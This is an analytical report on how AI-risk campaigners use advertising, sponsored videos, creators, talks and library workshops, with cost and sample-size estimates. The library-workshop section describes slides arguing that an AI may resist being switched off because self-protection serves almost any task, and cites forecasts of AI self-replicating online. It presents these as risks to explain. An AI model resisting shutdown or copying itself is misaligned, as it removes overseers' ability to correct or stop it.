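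The largest of these experiments outside elections measured clicks. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a trial by Ganga Shreedhar, Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. They advertised local climate talks to over 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Randomly chosen groups of users each got one version of the advertisement during the week before the talk. Some versions told people to come and others politely invited them. The pictures showed a protest, effects of climate change such as flooding, or a diverse group of people.

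Commands drew more engagement than invitations, and pictures of climate damage did better than the other two kinds of picture. Ads that combined a command with a picture of damage did best. People over 45 were more likely to click, which may help groups that want to reach older residents, although Facebook's users also tend to be older. Results differed between the three cities.

Earlier focus groups had preferred the polite version, so people were wrong about what would move them, or at least about what they would click on. This matters to AI campaigners because Engagious's dial tests and the American ranking that put jobs first and extinction last also relied on what people reported finding compelling. Those results could be wrong in the same way, and a cheap test with real advertisements would show whether they are.

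Shreedhar goes too far in concluding that "asking nicely backfires". Everyone in the trial saw some version of the advertisement, so the results show that the polite version did worse than the urgent one, but not that it put people off. A click also doesn't show that the user went to the talk or thought differently about the climate afterwards.

### Are people easier to persuade about an unfamiliar issue?

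There is good reason to expect advertising to have larger effects for AI than for presidential candidates. By the autumn of 2016, almost every American had spent months or decades forming an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so one more minute of video added little. Someone who has never considered whether AI could escape human control has no such opinion, so the first clear explanation they hear might influence them a lot.

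The experiments fit this idea without proving it. The climate videos did better than the presidential advertisements, but they also ran for a month, used speakers chosen for the audience and aimed to change factual beliefs, which may be easier to shift than a vote. Climate change was also already familiar to Republicans in 2021. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found similarly small effects whatever the message or audience, but they studied a single race between two extremely famous people, so we can't infer from their results how advertising would work on a subject that viewers barely know.

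The Texas result suggests that a lack of competing messages may matter as much as a lack of familiarity. Voters already knew Rick Perry, but his advertisements still produced a large, brief gain when they ran before his opponents had begun to advertise heavily. AI campaigners are losing the advantage of having little competition. Anthropic and Meta both ran reassuring advertisements about AI and humanity in the summer of 2026, according to Marketing Brew's *Amid growing AI distrust, humanity takes a front seat in advertising*.

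Most Americans have already decided that they want AI regulated, so advertisements with that message resemble late-campaign advertising to people who have picked a side. Probably far fewer have heard a reason why a superintelligence would be hard to control. If advertising works better when its message is unfamiliar, an explanatory film should raise awareness more than "Protect What's Human" raises support for regulation. By the same reasoning, *Do not accept* may waste its best opportunity by leaving the explanation to a website.

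An opinion that forms quickly may also fade quickly. Someone with no prior view has no existing beliefs to support the new one, and the next week's news about prices or war can make them forget it. No one has measured whether this happens with opinions about AI.

### The cost of persuading one person in North Carolina

A campaign's cost per person persuaded is its cost per person reached, divided by the persuasion effect. North Carolina has about 8.7 million adults. If the institute's $1.2 million reached half of them, it would have spent about 28 cents per person. At $20 per thousand impressions, each person would have seen an advertisement about 14 times.

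If the advertisements changed the views of one in a hundred people they reached, each change cost $0.28 ÷ 0.01, or about $28, when the effect was largest. The cost of a change that lasts is that figure divided by the share of the effect that remains. The table uses an assumed half-life of two weeks, which leaves a quarter of the effect after four weeks. The half-life, the reach and the three persuasion effects are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

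| Persuasion effect | People persuaded at first | Cost per person | Still persuaded after four weeks | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 21,750 | $55 | 5,400 | $221 |
| 1 point | 43,500 | $28 | 10,900 | $110 |
| 3 points | 130,500 | $9 | 32,600 | $37 |

The effect assumed in the middle row is slightly larger than the 0.7 points that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found for voting intentions. The one in the bottom row is closer to what the climate videos achieved. If the advertisements reached nearly every adult, the cost per person reached would be half as much, but each person would have seen them half as often, and the effect would probably be smaller.

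The result depends most on how quickly the effect fades. If it halved every three days, closer to what happened in Texas, a one-point effect would leave about 70 people persuaded after four weeks, at a cost of nearly $18,000 each. Vaccine and anti-smoking campaigns have often dealt with fading effects by running for years, which costs far more than $1.2 million.

A brief effect can still be useful if the campaign times it well. North Carolina's House of Representatives has 120 districts, so 43,500 newly worried residents is about 360 in each. If they hear about an AI bill in the week of the vote and some of them call their representative, it hardly matters that most will have stopped worrying by the summer. Several of the institute's five states were considering AI laws when the advertisements began, which makes the timing sensible. But the benefit depends on telling viewers about the vote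 and whom to call, because otherwise the worry fades without effect.

Campaigners should also consider what kind of change $28 has bought. Someone who moves from mild opposition to mild support for regulation will probably do nothing about it. A campaign gains far more from a person who starts to count AI among the two issues that decide their vote, but such people may be much harder to win.

### Why a one-point effect is hard to detect

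In this example, a one-point effect means 43,500 people, but an ordinary opinion poll has almost no chance of detecting it. Researchers estimate how many people they need in each group with the formula 16 × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the share who hold the view beforehand and d is the change they want to detect. The 16 reflects the conventions that a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and only a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent one.

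At a baseline of 50%, detecting a one-point change requires 16 × 0.25 / 0.01², or 40,000 people in each group. If each interview cost $10, the 80,000 interviews would cost $800,000, two-thirds of what the advertisements cost. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the change.

| View being measured | Share who hold it beforehand | Change to detect | People needed in each group |
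|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a threat | 50% | 5 points | 1,600 |
| AI is a threat | 50% | 3 points | 4,400 |
| AI is a threat | 50% | 1 point | 40,000 |
| AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% | 1 point | 9,000 |

The 6% in the last row is the share of voters who put AI among their top two issues in Jain's poll. Random samples vary less when few people hold a view, so the same one-point change is easier to detect. Measuring a change in how important voters think AI is, which 80,000 Hours sees as the main thing missing, therefore takes fewer respondents than measuring a change in concern.

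Researchers can reduce the sample further by interviewing the same people before and after the advertisements, because a person's first answer helps predict the second. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, the number of people needed falls from 40,000 to 40,000 × (1 − 0.8²), or 14,400. However, each person has to answer twice, and those who drop out may differ from those who stay.

Given these numbers, a campaign also can't learn much from a poll that shows no change. Suppose the institute had interviewed 1,000 people in North Carolina and 1,000 in South Carolina after its advertisements ran and found no difference. The margin of error would have been more than four points either way, so the poll could have shown this result whether the advertisements had persuaded nobody or more than 100,000 people.

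### A trial that randomises media markets

Campaigners could test their advertising by copying the Texas experiment. Researchers could exclude the Bay Area and the largest cities from the 210 US media markets, then choose 60 of the rest and pair them by size, past votes and existing concern about AI. A coin toss would decide which market in each pair gets four weeks of advertising. Local television suits this design because a station's audience is mostly inside its market, and streaming services can restrict advertisements to the counties in that market.

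The trial needs many markets as well as many people, because people in the same market tend to give similar answers. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of interviews by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of interviews in each market and r is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between markets. The next table assumes 18,000 interviews and an r of only 0.005.

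| Markets | Interviews in each | Interviews in each group after the adjustment | Smallest change detectable from 50% | Smallest change detectable from 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,500 | 1,060 | 6.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 60 | 300 | 3,600 | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 120 | 150 | 5,200 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |

With 12 markets, the 9,000 people in each group give about as much information as 1,060 people chosen independently. Spreading the same interviews over 60 markets makes the trial nearly twice as sensitive. Pairing the markets carefully and surveying people beforehand would make it more sensitive still. A single state would have too few media markets, since even North Carolina has only a handful.

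The trial would cost about $2 million, which is less than a national campaign and a quarter of the maximum budget for "Protect What's Human". If the 30 markets that get advertising have 400,000 adults each, the advertisements would cost roughly $1.7 million at the North Carolina rate of about 14 cents per adult. Two rounds of 18,000 interviews at $10 each, one in the last week of advertising and another two months later, would add $360,000. Most of the money would therefore go to advertisements that a campaign might have bought anyway.

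Interviewers should present it as a general survey about life in the area, so that people don't guess its purpose. It could first ask which issues will decide their vote, then what might threaten humanity this century, and only later mention AI. The researchers could also count petition signatures and letters by postcode, which MIRI's form would nearly allow. Those counts show whether people act, and they don't depend on anyone answering a survey.

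A campaign that insists on advertising in every market can randomise the starting dates instead. For example, half the markets could begin in February and half in April, and researchers would compare the two groups in March. But the comparison ends when the second group begins, so researchers can't measure how long the effect lasts.

Tests inside an advertising platform cost even less, but they measure only how each advertisement performs with the audience the platform selects for it. Platforms show each advertisement to the users their software predicts will respond, so two versions can reach different kinds of people. A version about children might get more responses because the software showed it to more parents.

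Even a 60-market trial could underestimate the effect of a famous film, because people in the comparison markets may see it online. The result would also depend on timing, since an advertisement about runaway AI might work much better the day after a real incident than in a quiet month. The institute bought its advertising before the attack on Hugging Face and MIRI launched its film after it, so even a good test of one campaign would be an uncertain guide to the other.

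## What do sponsored videos and online creators add?

ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. A paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. These figures, from an April 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, show why groups with an unfamiliar message pay creators who already have an audience. A successful long video also costs far less than short advertisements for the same amount of viewers' attention. There is much less evidence on whether it changes what viewers believe.

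### Paying for someone else's audience

People who like a presenter will often watch a video on a subject they would never search for. A new channel has no such followers, and YouTube has little information about who might enjoy the channel's videos. ControlAI (2026) published 14 videos with creators between December 2024 and January 2026. Together, the creators have more than 20 million subscribers, though this total counts people once for each creator they follow.

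Sponsors and creators rarely publish their prices. One creator in the online discussion of Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025) estimated that a long video with a million views earns $30,000 to $70,000 from a sponsor. At that rate, 1.8 million views would cost $54,000 to $126,000, or 3 to 7 cents per view.

The sponsor also gives up some control of the message. Hank Green, who presented the SciShow episode, told the Post that he takes a range of views on AI seriously but leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". fromjason.xyz's *Zebras all the way down*, a critical essay about the episode, reports that Green read the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement almost word for word but left out "extinction". Viewers could have learned from that passage that Nobel laureates are worried about AI, but not that they are worried about extinction.

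### Channels that campaigners run

A campaign group can build a large audience of its own, but it takes money and some luck. In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours started a channel called AI in Context. Its first long video retold *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control, and its second was about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours had expected the first to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, but by late December it had 8.9 million and the second had 2.7 million.

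The team attributes its success to cinematic production, a likeable presenter, a strong story and constant testing of titles and thumbnails. It also announced the first video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, an advantage few new channels have.

Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had the most views of the ten or so channels that Abramovitch and Chen compared. It had also spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

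### Training creators

Other groups try to produce more creators who can talk about AI. The Frame Fellowship brought about a dozen experienced creators to the Bay Area for eight weeks, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about romance novels. They had to devote 60% of their posts in that period to AI's impact on society. Those posts could cover workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator, whose application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, announced a paid three-month fellowship for 20 people.

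The least conventional programme was Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long camp in Berkeley in July 2026 that MIRI partly funded. Nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived rent-free at a conference centre. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. The videos could be about anything that wasn't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed".

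The organisers worked hard to convince participants that they didn't have to mention AI. They thought creators who felt free to be silly would make more authentic videos and earn the trust of their own niche audiences. They also hoped to build a network of well-known friends. An organiser who works for MIRI said the movement could call on these creators if it ever needed to.

Sixty people posting daily for a month make about 1,800 videos, and popularity online is so uneven that one hit could justify the camp's whole cost. But if the hit is a cake video by someone who never mentions AI, the campaign has gained only a contact. The camp's value depends on what its participants post over the next few years, so MIRI would learn very little from counting July's views.

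### How much attention does a dollar buy?

Marcus Abramovitch, who distributes grants through the funding site Manifund, tried to compare these channels by cost. His measure, set out by Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, starts with the time people spend watching and adjusts it for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

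The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for someone with more influence. Fidelity is how well a minute of the video gets its message across, compared with a minute by Robert Miles, an early YouTuber on AI safety. Alignment runs from 1 for exactly the message the funder wants to −1 for its opposite. Abramovitch then divides the result by the channel's cost, which includes unpaid work and is net of advertising income.

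If a 20-minute video costs $100,000 and gets a million views, and the average viewer watches a third of it, the total watch time is about 6.7 million minutes. Multiplying that by weights of 4, 0.5 and 1 gives 13.3 million adjusted minutes, or 133 per dollar.

Abramovitch found that good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. The best value came from channels that earned some of their own money and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Promoting a video with YouTube ads and running a Super Bowl ad each bought about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

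Several creators disputed the data. Abramovitch had estimated that Miles's work cost $1 million and that people watched it for about 32 million minutes. Miles replied that his grants came to about $300,000, that his channel had 46 million minutes of viewing time, and that his work for the larger channel Computerphile had much more. By his calculation, the analysis had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. The cost figures differed partly because the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's own time. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, said the analysis had also missed most of the time people spent watching his clips, and he corrected his figure from 18 minutes per dollar to 160.

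The weights are harder to correct because they depend on what the funder wants. Abramovitch raised Miles's audience weight after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. He met nearly all of them at Mox or a local social evening, and accepted that this biased the answers towards San Francisco. He was looking for future AI researchers, and wrote that he would rather attract a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. People campaigning for a law have no reason to share that preference, since the developer can also vote. For campaigns outside the tech hubs, the unadjusted minutes are a better starting point than Abramovitch's final ranking.

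Commenters also doubted that every minute watched is equally valuable, because a viewer's first minute on AI risk probably teaches more than their hundredth. Counting minutes therefore favours long videos. When one commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context. Abramovitch replied that people seldom act on a one-minute clip, while a podcast or a book can change their plans.

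The most important objection for a public campaign is that minutes watched are only a means to an end. One commenter likened measuring them to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. The comparison of channels also leaves out those that failed, which makes videos look like a safer investment than they are.

### A long video and a short advertisement compared

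The table compares AI in Context's videos with 15-second advertisements on YouTube, at Abramovitch's price of 3 cents per view. It includes the cost of making the videos but not of making the advertisements.

| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video | 15-second advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $160,000 | $174,000 | $160,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million | 5.3 million |
| Minutes watched | 84 million | 25 million | 1.3 million |
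| Cost per view | 1.8 cents | 6.4 cents | 3 cents |
| Cost per minute | 0.2 cents | 0.7 cents | 12 cents |

A minute of attention cost about 60 times as much through the advertisement as through the first video, and 17 times as much as through the second. The average view of *AI 2027* lasted over nine minutes, which is long enough to explain why a superintelligence might be hard to control; 15 seconds is not. But if campaigners only want to show a short message to as many people as possible, the advertisement would have been better value than the second video.

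The advertisement is also more predictable. If *AI 2027* had received 50,000 views, the most its makers expected, each minute watched would have cost about 34 cents, nearly three times as much as a minute of the advertisement.

Campaigners can choose where an advertisement runs, but not where a popular YouTube video is watched. If a third of the audience for *AI 2027* is American, and 3.5% of those viewers live in Ohio, in line with the state's share of the US population, then people in Ohio watched about a million of the 84 million minutes, and the video cost 16 cents for each of those minutes. The advertisement would therefore be slightly better value for a campaign that cares only about Ohio, but the video would still be about 20 times cheaper per minute for one that wants to reach the whole country.

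### Who is watching?

Very little audience data is public, and none of the data cited here separates viewers in small towns from those in cities. 80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who watches its videos. The assumption that a third of viewers are American comes from Trazzi's TikTok account, where 88% of the audience is over 25 and 61% is over 35. Those ages suggest that even TikTok can reach middle-aged voters, though Trazzi published the figures to show that his audience deserved a higher weight. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who makes videos about AI and work, told the Post that about 70% of her audience is female and that she has followers in the African diaspora, the United States, Britain and East Africa.

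YouTube's recommendations carried *AI 2027* beyond 80,000 Hours' existing supporters. Only 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, as did 1.1% of the second video's. People also became more likely to click on *AI 2027* as it spread from newsletter readers to viewers who saw it recommended. But those viewers may well have already watched videos about technology, because YouTube recommends videos to people who are likely to click on them. SciShow's viewers come for science in general, so some of them had probably never chosen a video about AI, but they aren't typical of the public either.

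One commenter on Abramovitch's analysis argued that even a short clip is useful because it "bends" a person's feed towards more videos on AI risk. The best experiment on creators, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), casts doubt on this. Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election. They encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and paid some of them for correct answers in fortnightly quizzes about the creators. The paid participants watched dozens of these videos, but the political mix of the other content they saw barely changed. If AI videos work the same way, a campaign can't assume that people who watch one will be shown more.

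### Do the videos change beliefs?

Chmel and colleagues found that creators can change opinions. Participants paid to follow progressive creators ended up about 0.1 standard deviations further left on policy than those paid to follow non-political ones. That is about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, as large as the best results from advertising. Part of the gap arose because those who followed non-political creators moved to the right. In January, after the election, participants who had followed progressive creators still favoured liberal causes when asked to choose where to donate.

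The study is especially relevant to the Frame Fellowship because it tested a similar programme. Twenty of the creators were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, who had each added around ten videos on subjects such as climate change and public health to their usual output. They had slightly larger effects on policy views than creators who talked about politics all the time. This supports the Berkeley organisers' decision to let creators keep making their own kind of videos, as long as they eventually mention AI.

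A sponsor who pays for one video should expect much less, because participants watched 11 to 15 videos from each of five creators over four and a half months and could earn up to $180 from the quizzes. People who were only recommended the creators watched far fewer videos. Following the creators also didn't make participants more likely to vote, attend a protest or take part in politics in other ways, although turnout was already unusually high that year.

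No one appears to have run a similar experiment with videos about extinction risk. The Existential Risk Observatory's tests of its articles and videos come closest. Its founder reports that on average 22% of participants changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and did not change back. He also estimates that the group's media work has changed the minds of 1.8 million people. That estimate relies on circulation figures, which he accepts may be too high, and assumes that someone flicking through a newspaper responds like a survey participant who has been asked to read.

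Videos can lead viewers to act when creators ask them to. A video by the small channel Siliconversations that was entirely about emailing representatives through ControlAI's website led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. Trazzi, citing people at ControlAI, said that was far more than a collaboration with the much larger Rational Animations had produced. That is 2.5 emails per hundred views, but the share of viewers who wrote may be lower, since one person can send several emails. Across all its work in Britain and the United States, ControlAI counts over 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people, or about five each. The Siliconversations viewers may also have been worried about AI before watching.

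People's agreement may not last if they are given nothing to do. The makers of *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about AI risk, want it to reach people in places like Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas. Shapira told them in an interview on his YouTube show that many people hear these discussions and say they are on his side, but then walk away and "it kind of dissipates". 80,000 Hours wants its viewers to act but isn't sure what to ask of them.

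### Trust and sponsorship

In Chmel and colleagues' experiment, participants found the mostly apolitical creators more informative and trustworthy than the political ones, and the effects were greatest among those who felt most connected to the creators they followed. Sponsors hope to benefit from this trust, but payment could damage it, because viewers who learn that a favourite creator was paid to warn about AI may wonder whether the creator believes the warning.

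American election regulators don't require disclosure of payments to creators, which makes the payments hard to count. Paying creators is becoming more common in ordinary politics. Pew Research Center's *Social media influencers' role in the CA gubernatorial race* (2026) describes candidates such as the billionaire Tom Steyer paying creators to promote their messages. AI campaigners would be wise to name the sponsor in every video anyway, since their case against AI companies depends partly on being more honest than the companies are. No one has tested how much a sponsor's name weakens a warning about AI. A participant in the Berkeley camp who builds a following with jokes and campaigns on AI two years later may have no current payment to declare, though viewers might still want to know about the month of free housing.

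CJ the X, a video essayist who was a mentor at the camp and has advised MIRI on communications, thinks the campaigners themselves put people off. CJ complained to Transformer that the people who warn that AI might kill everybody love it and use it more than anyone else CJ knows. CJ had told MIRI staff at an earlier retreat that "everyone hates you guys". A participant named Wyn said many people in AI safety talk like robots, and compared them to Mark Zuckerberg. These are only two people's impressions.

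Creators from elsewhere could help with this, as long as they keep their own way of talking. Both the Frame Fellowship and the camp brought creators to the Bay Area to learn about AI from people there. Oganah said that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". A programme in Ohio or North Carolina would cost less to house and might recruit creators whose followers live nearby, though it would have fewer local experts.

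Viewers can also lose trust in a creator for reasons unrelated to the campaign. ControlAI had paid for an endorsement from Green, who has more than 12 million followers and is one of the best-liked science presenters on YouTube. In the summer of 2026, fans accused him of using AI to produce his videos. Scientific American reports that the phrase that made them suspicious, "I appreciate the pushback", was his own, but that he admitted relying heavily on ChatGPT in his research for scripts. He apologised and said he would make fewer videos, according to Rogelberg (2026). Some of his audience now wondered how much of his work was his own.

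## What changes when people hear the argument in person?

An hour with a good speaker can raise people's estimate of the risk, at least briefly. The best evidence comes from a book talk at Harvard, where five times as many of the people surveyed became more worried as became less worried. Nobody contacted them again to see whether the change lasted. Experiments on doorstep conversations show that people can hold a new view for months, but those conversations were about prejudice, not technology. The main limit is scale. The AI Safety Awareness Project's library workshops have reached about 20 people at a time.

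### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public lecture on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spent about 13 minutes summarising the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues, for example that a language model trained on human writing may be better able to understand human goals than earlier kinds of AI.

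Attendees answered the same questions anonymously on their phones before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages.

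About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89. The average estimate among those 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

| Had heard the argument before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
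|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all and, judging by the totals, also moved up.

The top row matters most for outreach in places where few people know the argument, but it describes only 15 people. Nine of them moved up, but the true rate among similar newcomers could be anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths. The survey also asked about earlier knowledge only after the event, and people surprised by the talk might have underestimated how much they had known, which would exaggerate the pattern. But all the groups began with similar estimates, so newcomers didn't move more simply because they started lower.

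Attendees' confidence in their estimates rose too, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimate tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that beliefs really changed. It is weak evidence, because attendees who wanted to agree with an impressive speaker could have reported both a higher estimate and more confidence.

### How much of the room moved?

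According to the study's abstract, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound bigger than it was. The median answer moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, and a person who went from 59% to 61% would count as moving 20 points. The average change of about six points is a better summary.

Twenty-nine people moved up and 6 moved down, for a net shift of 23. That is 26% of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, but only 13% of the 180 who attended, if nobody else moved. The true figure could be higher or lower because 40 people answered only the first survey, 24 answered only the second, and about 27 answered neither. Some of the 40 may have left early because the talk annoyed or bored them.

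Among the matched participants, the share who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%, a change of about seven people. This measure is easier to compare with the advertising experiments, which mostly counted how many people switched sides on a question. Again assuming that nobody else changed, the gain for the whole audience is about four points, which is close to the best results from advertising.

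The study had no control group. That matters less than it would for an advertising campaign, since little news is likely to break within an hour, but it leaves demand effects (people giving the answers they think the researchers want) unmeasured. Soares was the speaker and an author of both the book and the study. The anonymous format helps, and so does asking for the same rating twice instead of asking people whether they had changed, as Wilson did in his pilot. A follow-up survey a month later would have helped more.

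The audience was also unusual. Everyone had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and nearly half said they already knew a great deal about the subject or were experts. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The audience put the risk at about 50% before the talk, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The results therefore show how an hour of argument affects people who were already worried and came to hear more.

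### Workshops in public libraries

The AI Safety Awareness Project works with audiences closer to the general public. It reports in its slides for librarians, *AI Safety & Libraries* (2026), that more than 1,000 library patrons have attended its more than 50 workshops, or about 20 people per workshop. Chicago Public Library scheduled ten sessions at branches across the city in August 2025, six of them for older people. Seattle Public Library announced a similar series "by popular demand" in *Understanding AI for Older Adults* (2025), but cancelled at least one session. In Hawaii, the project co-hosted a library workshop with AARP, the association for older Americans, and a group called Tech Savvy Teens.

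AI Safety Awareness Project (2025) describes sessions of 60 to 90 minutes that include a short talk, live demonstrations of what AI can do, and a forecasting exercise. Participants guess how likely some future event is, and the facilitator shows them the current estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus. The 2026 slides show a 99% chance that an AI will scam someone without explicit instructions before 2030, and an 80% chance that one will copy itself across the internet like a virus by then. Someone who guessed 20% can see that forecasters expect far worse without having to take a campaigner's word for it. The exercise relies heavily on Metaculus's authority, though, and a good record on ordinary questions is limited evidence about events that have never happened.

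Extinction comes late in the workshop. The slides start with problems AI makes worse, such as scams, then cover new ones, such as people forming relationships with machines. They cover loss of control only in the last quarter, much like the script that worked best in Engagious's dial tests. The AI Safety Awareness Project then asks participants to imagine starting work at a kindergarten where the children are in charge, and asks whether they could take over from the children. The answer is meant to be an obvious yes, and the children stand for humanity.

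The slides then explain why a machine might resist its makers. An AI can't finish its current task if somebody switches it off or gives it a new goal, so protecting itself is useful for almost any task. The slide reads, "These aren't desires - they're strategies." MIRI's film lacked this step, according to rcc, and a facilitator has time to answer questions about it.

Some of the evidence in the slides is careless. One slidequotes a sentence about AI being the biggest existential risk and attributes it to six people, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who can't all have said it in those words. The slides also give 14.4% as AI researchers' average estimate of the chance of extinction. A few very high estimates pull that average up. In what appears to be the same survey, the median answer to the similar question used at Harvard was 5%. A sceptic who checked either claim would have good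 reason to doubt the other slides.

Attendance varies widely. The events site Luma lists 67 people for an AI Safety Awareness Project workshop in New York in 2026 and 10 for another workshop that year. The 67 is the project's largest in-person figure on Luma among those cited here. Only four went to the Austin session of its *Where is AI in 2025 and Where is it Going?*. These counts may include people who registered but didn't attend. Online, the project drew 121 people to the first of three sessions. The third covered loss of control, so anyone who attended only the first missed that subject.

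A library can draw a large audience to a session on AI without mentioning catastrophe. San Rafael Public Library's *AI Basics Draws a Full House at the Downtown Library* (2026) reports 57 and 59 visitors at two free sessions for beginners in a small Californian city, run with a local group of retired students. In San Rafael, at least, curiosity about using AI seems to attract people more than worry about it does.

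The project asks participants to fill in a survey at the end of each workshop, but it doesn't appear to have published any results. It could get better data from the exercise it already runs by having people write down their own estimate of extinction risk at the start, before seeing anyone else's, and asking them for a new estimate by text message a month later. With 50 workshops, this would be a much larger study than the one at Harvard.

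### Cafés, hot meals and street tables

Street interviews may reach people who would never register for a workshop. *Recap of bike trip street interviews across America* is a campaigner's account of interviewing people while travelling by bicycle and train from Chicago to the creators' camp in Berkeley in 2026. The interviewees included the city clerk of Danville, Iowa, a town of about 900. Hardly anyone had used the best AI systems or knew how quickly they were improving, but most people were already uneasy about AI or became so after a few minutes' thought.

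The cyclist led people through the argument with a series of questions: whether AI was already smarter than they were, whether it would keep improving, whether it would far exceed humans within 10 or 20 years, and what would happen then. By the last question, most people found the prospect frightening. It would be hard to answer any other way at that point, so the conversations are better evidence that people can follow the argument than of what they believe.

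The interviews also suggest why extinction ranks last in message tests. When asked whether AI might kill everyone, people said it sounded possible but showed little emotion. They were much more upset when the cyclist described a world in which machines did all the work and everyone was comfortable but nobody was needed. Most of the people the cyclist spoke to seemed to find that worse than extinction. These are one traveller's impressions, but they come from places that pollsters and campaigners rarely visit.

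Stalls have a poorer record. An organiser who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as gergo describes asking passers-by to vote for the most important of three topics by dropping a ping-pong ball into a jar, then talking to them about their choice. People liked it, but the organiser concluded that it was "probably not the best use of time" in the places they had tried. Stalls may do better at elite universities with a freshers' fair, where students arrive looking for something to join, but that is little help in a town without such a university.

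Other conversations about AI have had different aims. Organisers of an AI Café in Auburn, Alabama, wanted to answer narratives of doom, so people who think the warnings are wrong can use the same format. In Greater Manchester, researchers talked to residents about AI over hot meals, hoping to hear from communities that universities usually miss. According to a case study by NCCPE, the British centre for public engagement, those events led to a project in which researchers and residents planned work together as equals. Manchester Metropolitan University's *PEAS in PODs* (2025) describes that project, which ran from 2022 to 2025. It aimed to give residents more influence over research, so changing their opinion of extinction risk would not have counted as success.

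The Manchester approach is still useful to campaigners because it starts with a meal and a conversation. According to Good Things Foundation's *May 2026 Network Meet-up* (2026), many British library services found that expert talks on AI went "over the heads" of the audience, and preferred quizzes, informal conversation and staff learning alongside visitors. But Warwickshire's libraries got reasonable attendance at formal talks.

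### What canvassing experiments show

Political scientists have tested doorstep conversations far more rigorously than anyone has tested talks about AI. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in which campaigns visited, telephoned or wrote to randomly chosen American voters. Their best estimate of the effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero.

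There were exceptions. Contact long before election day could change people's minds, according to surveys taken immediately afterward, but the effect faded before the vote. Campaigns also had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't simply follow their party. AI resembles a ballot measure because supporters of both parties worry about it. That is some reason to expect outreach about AI to have an effect, as long as neither party makes opposition to AI its own cause.

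Deep canvassing is a different kind of conversation, in which both sides exchange personal experiences and the canvasser doesn't argue or judge. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in Miami in *Durably reducing transphobia*. The 56 canvassers spoke to voters for about ten minutes, following roughly these steps:

1. The canvasser says that the voter may have to decide on a law protecting transgender people, and asks what they think.
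2. They watch a short video with arguments from both sides.
3. The canvasser asks about a time when other people judged the voter for being different.
4. They discuss how that experience might resemble what transgender people go through.
5. The canvasser asks for the voter's opinion again, and whether the conversation has changed it.

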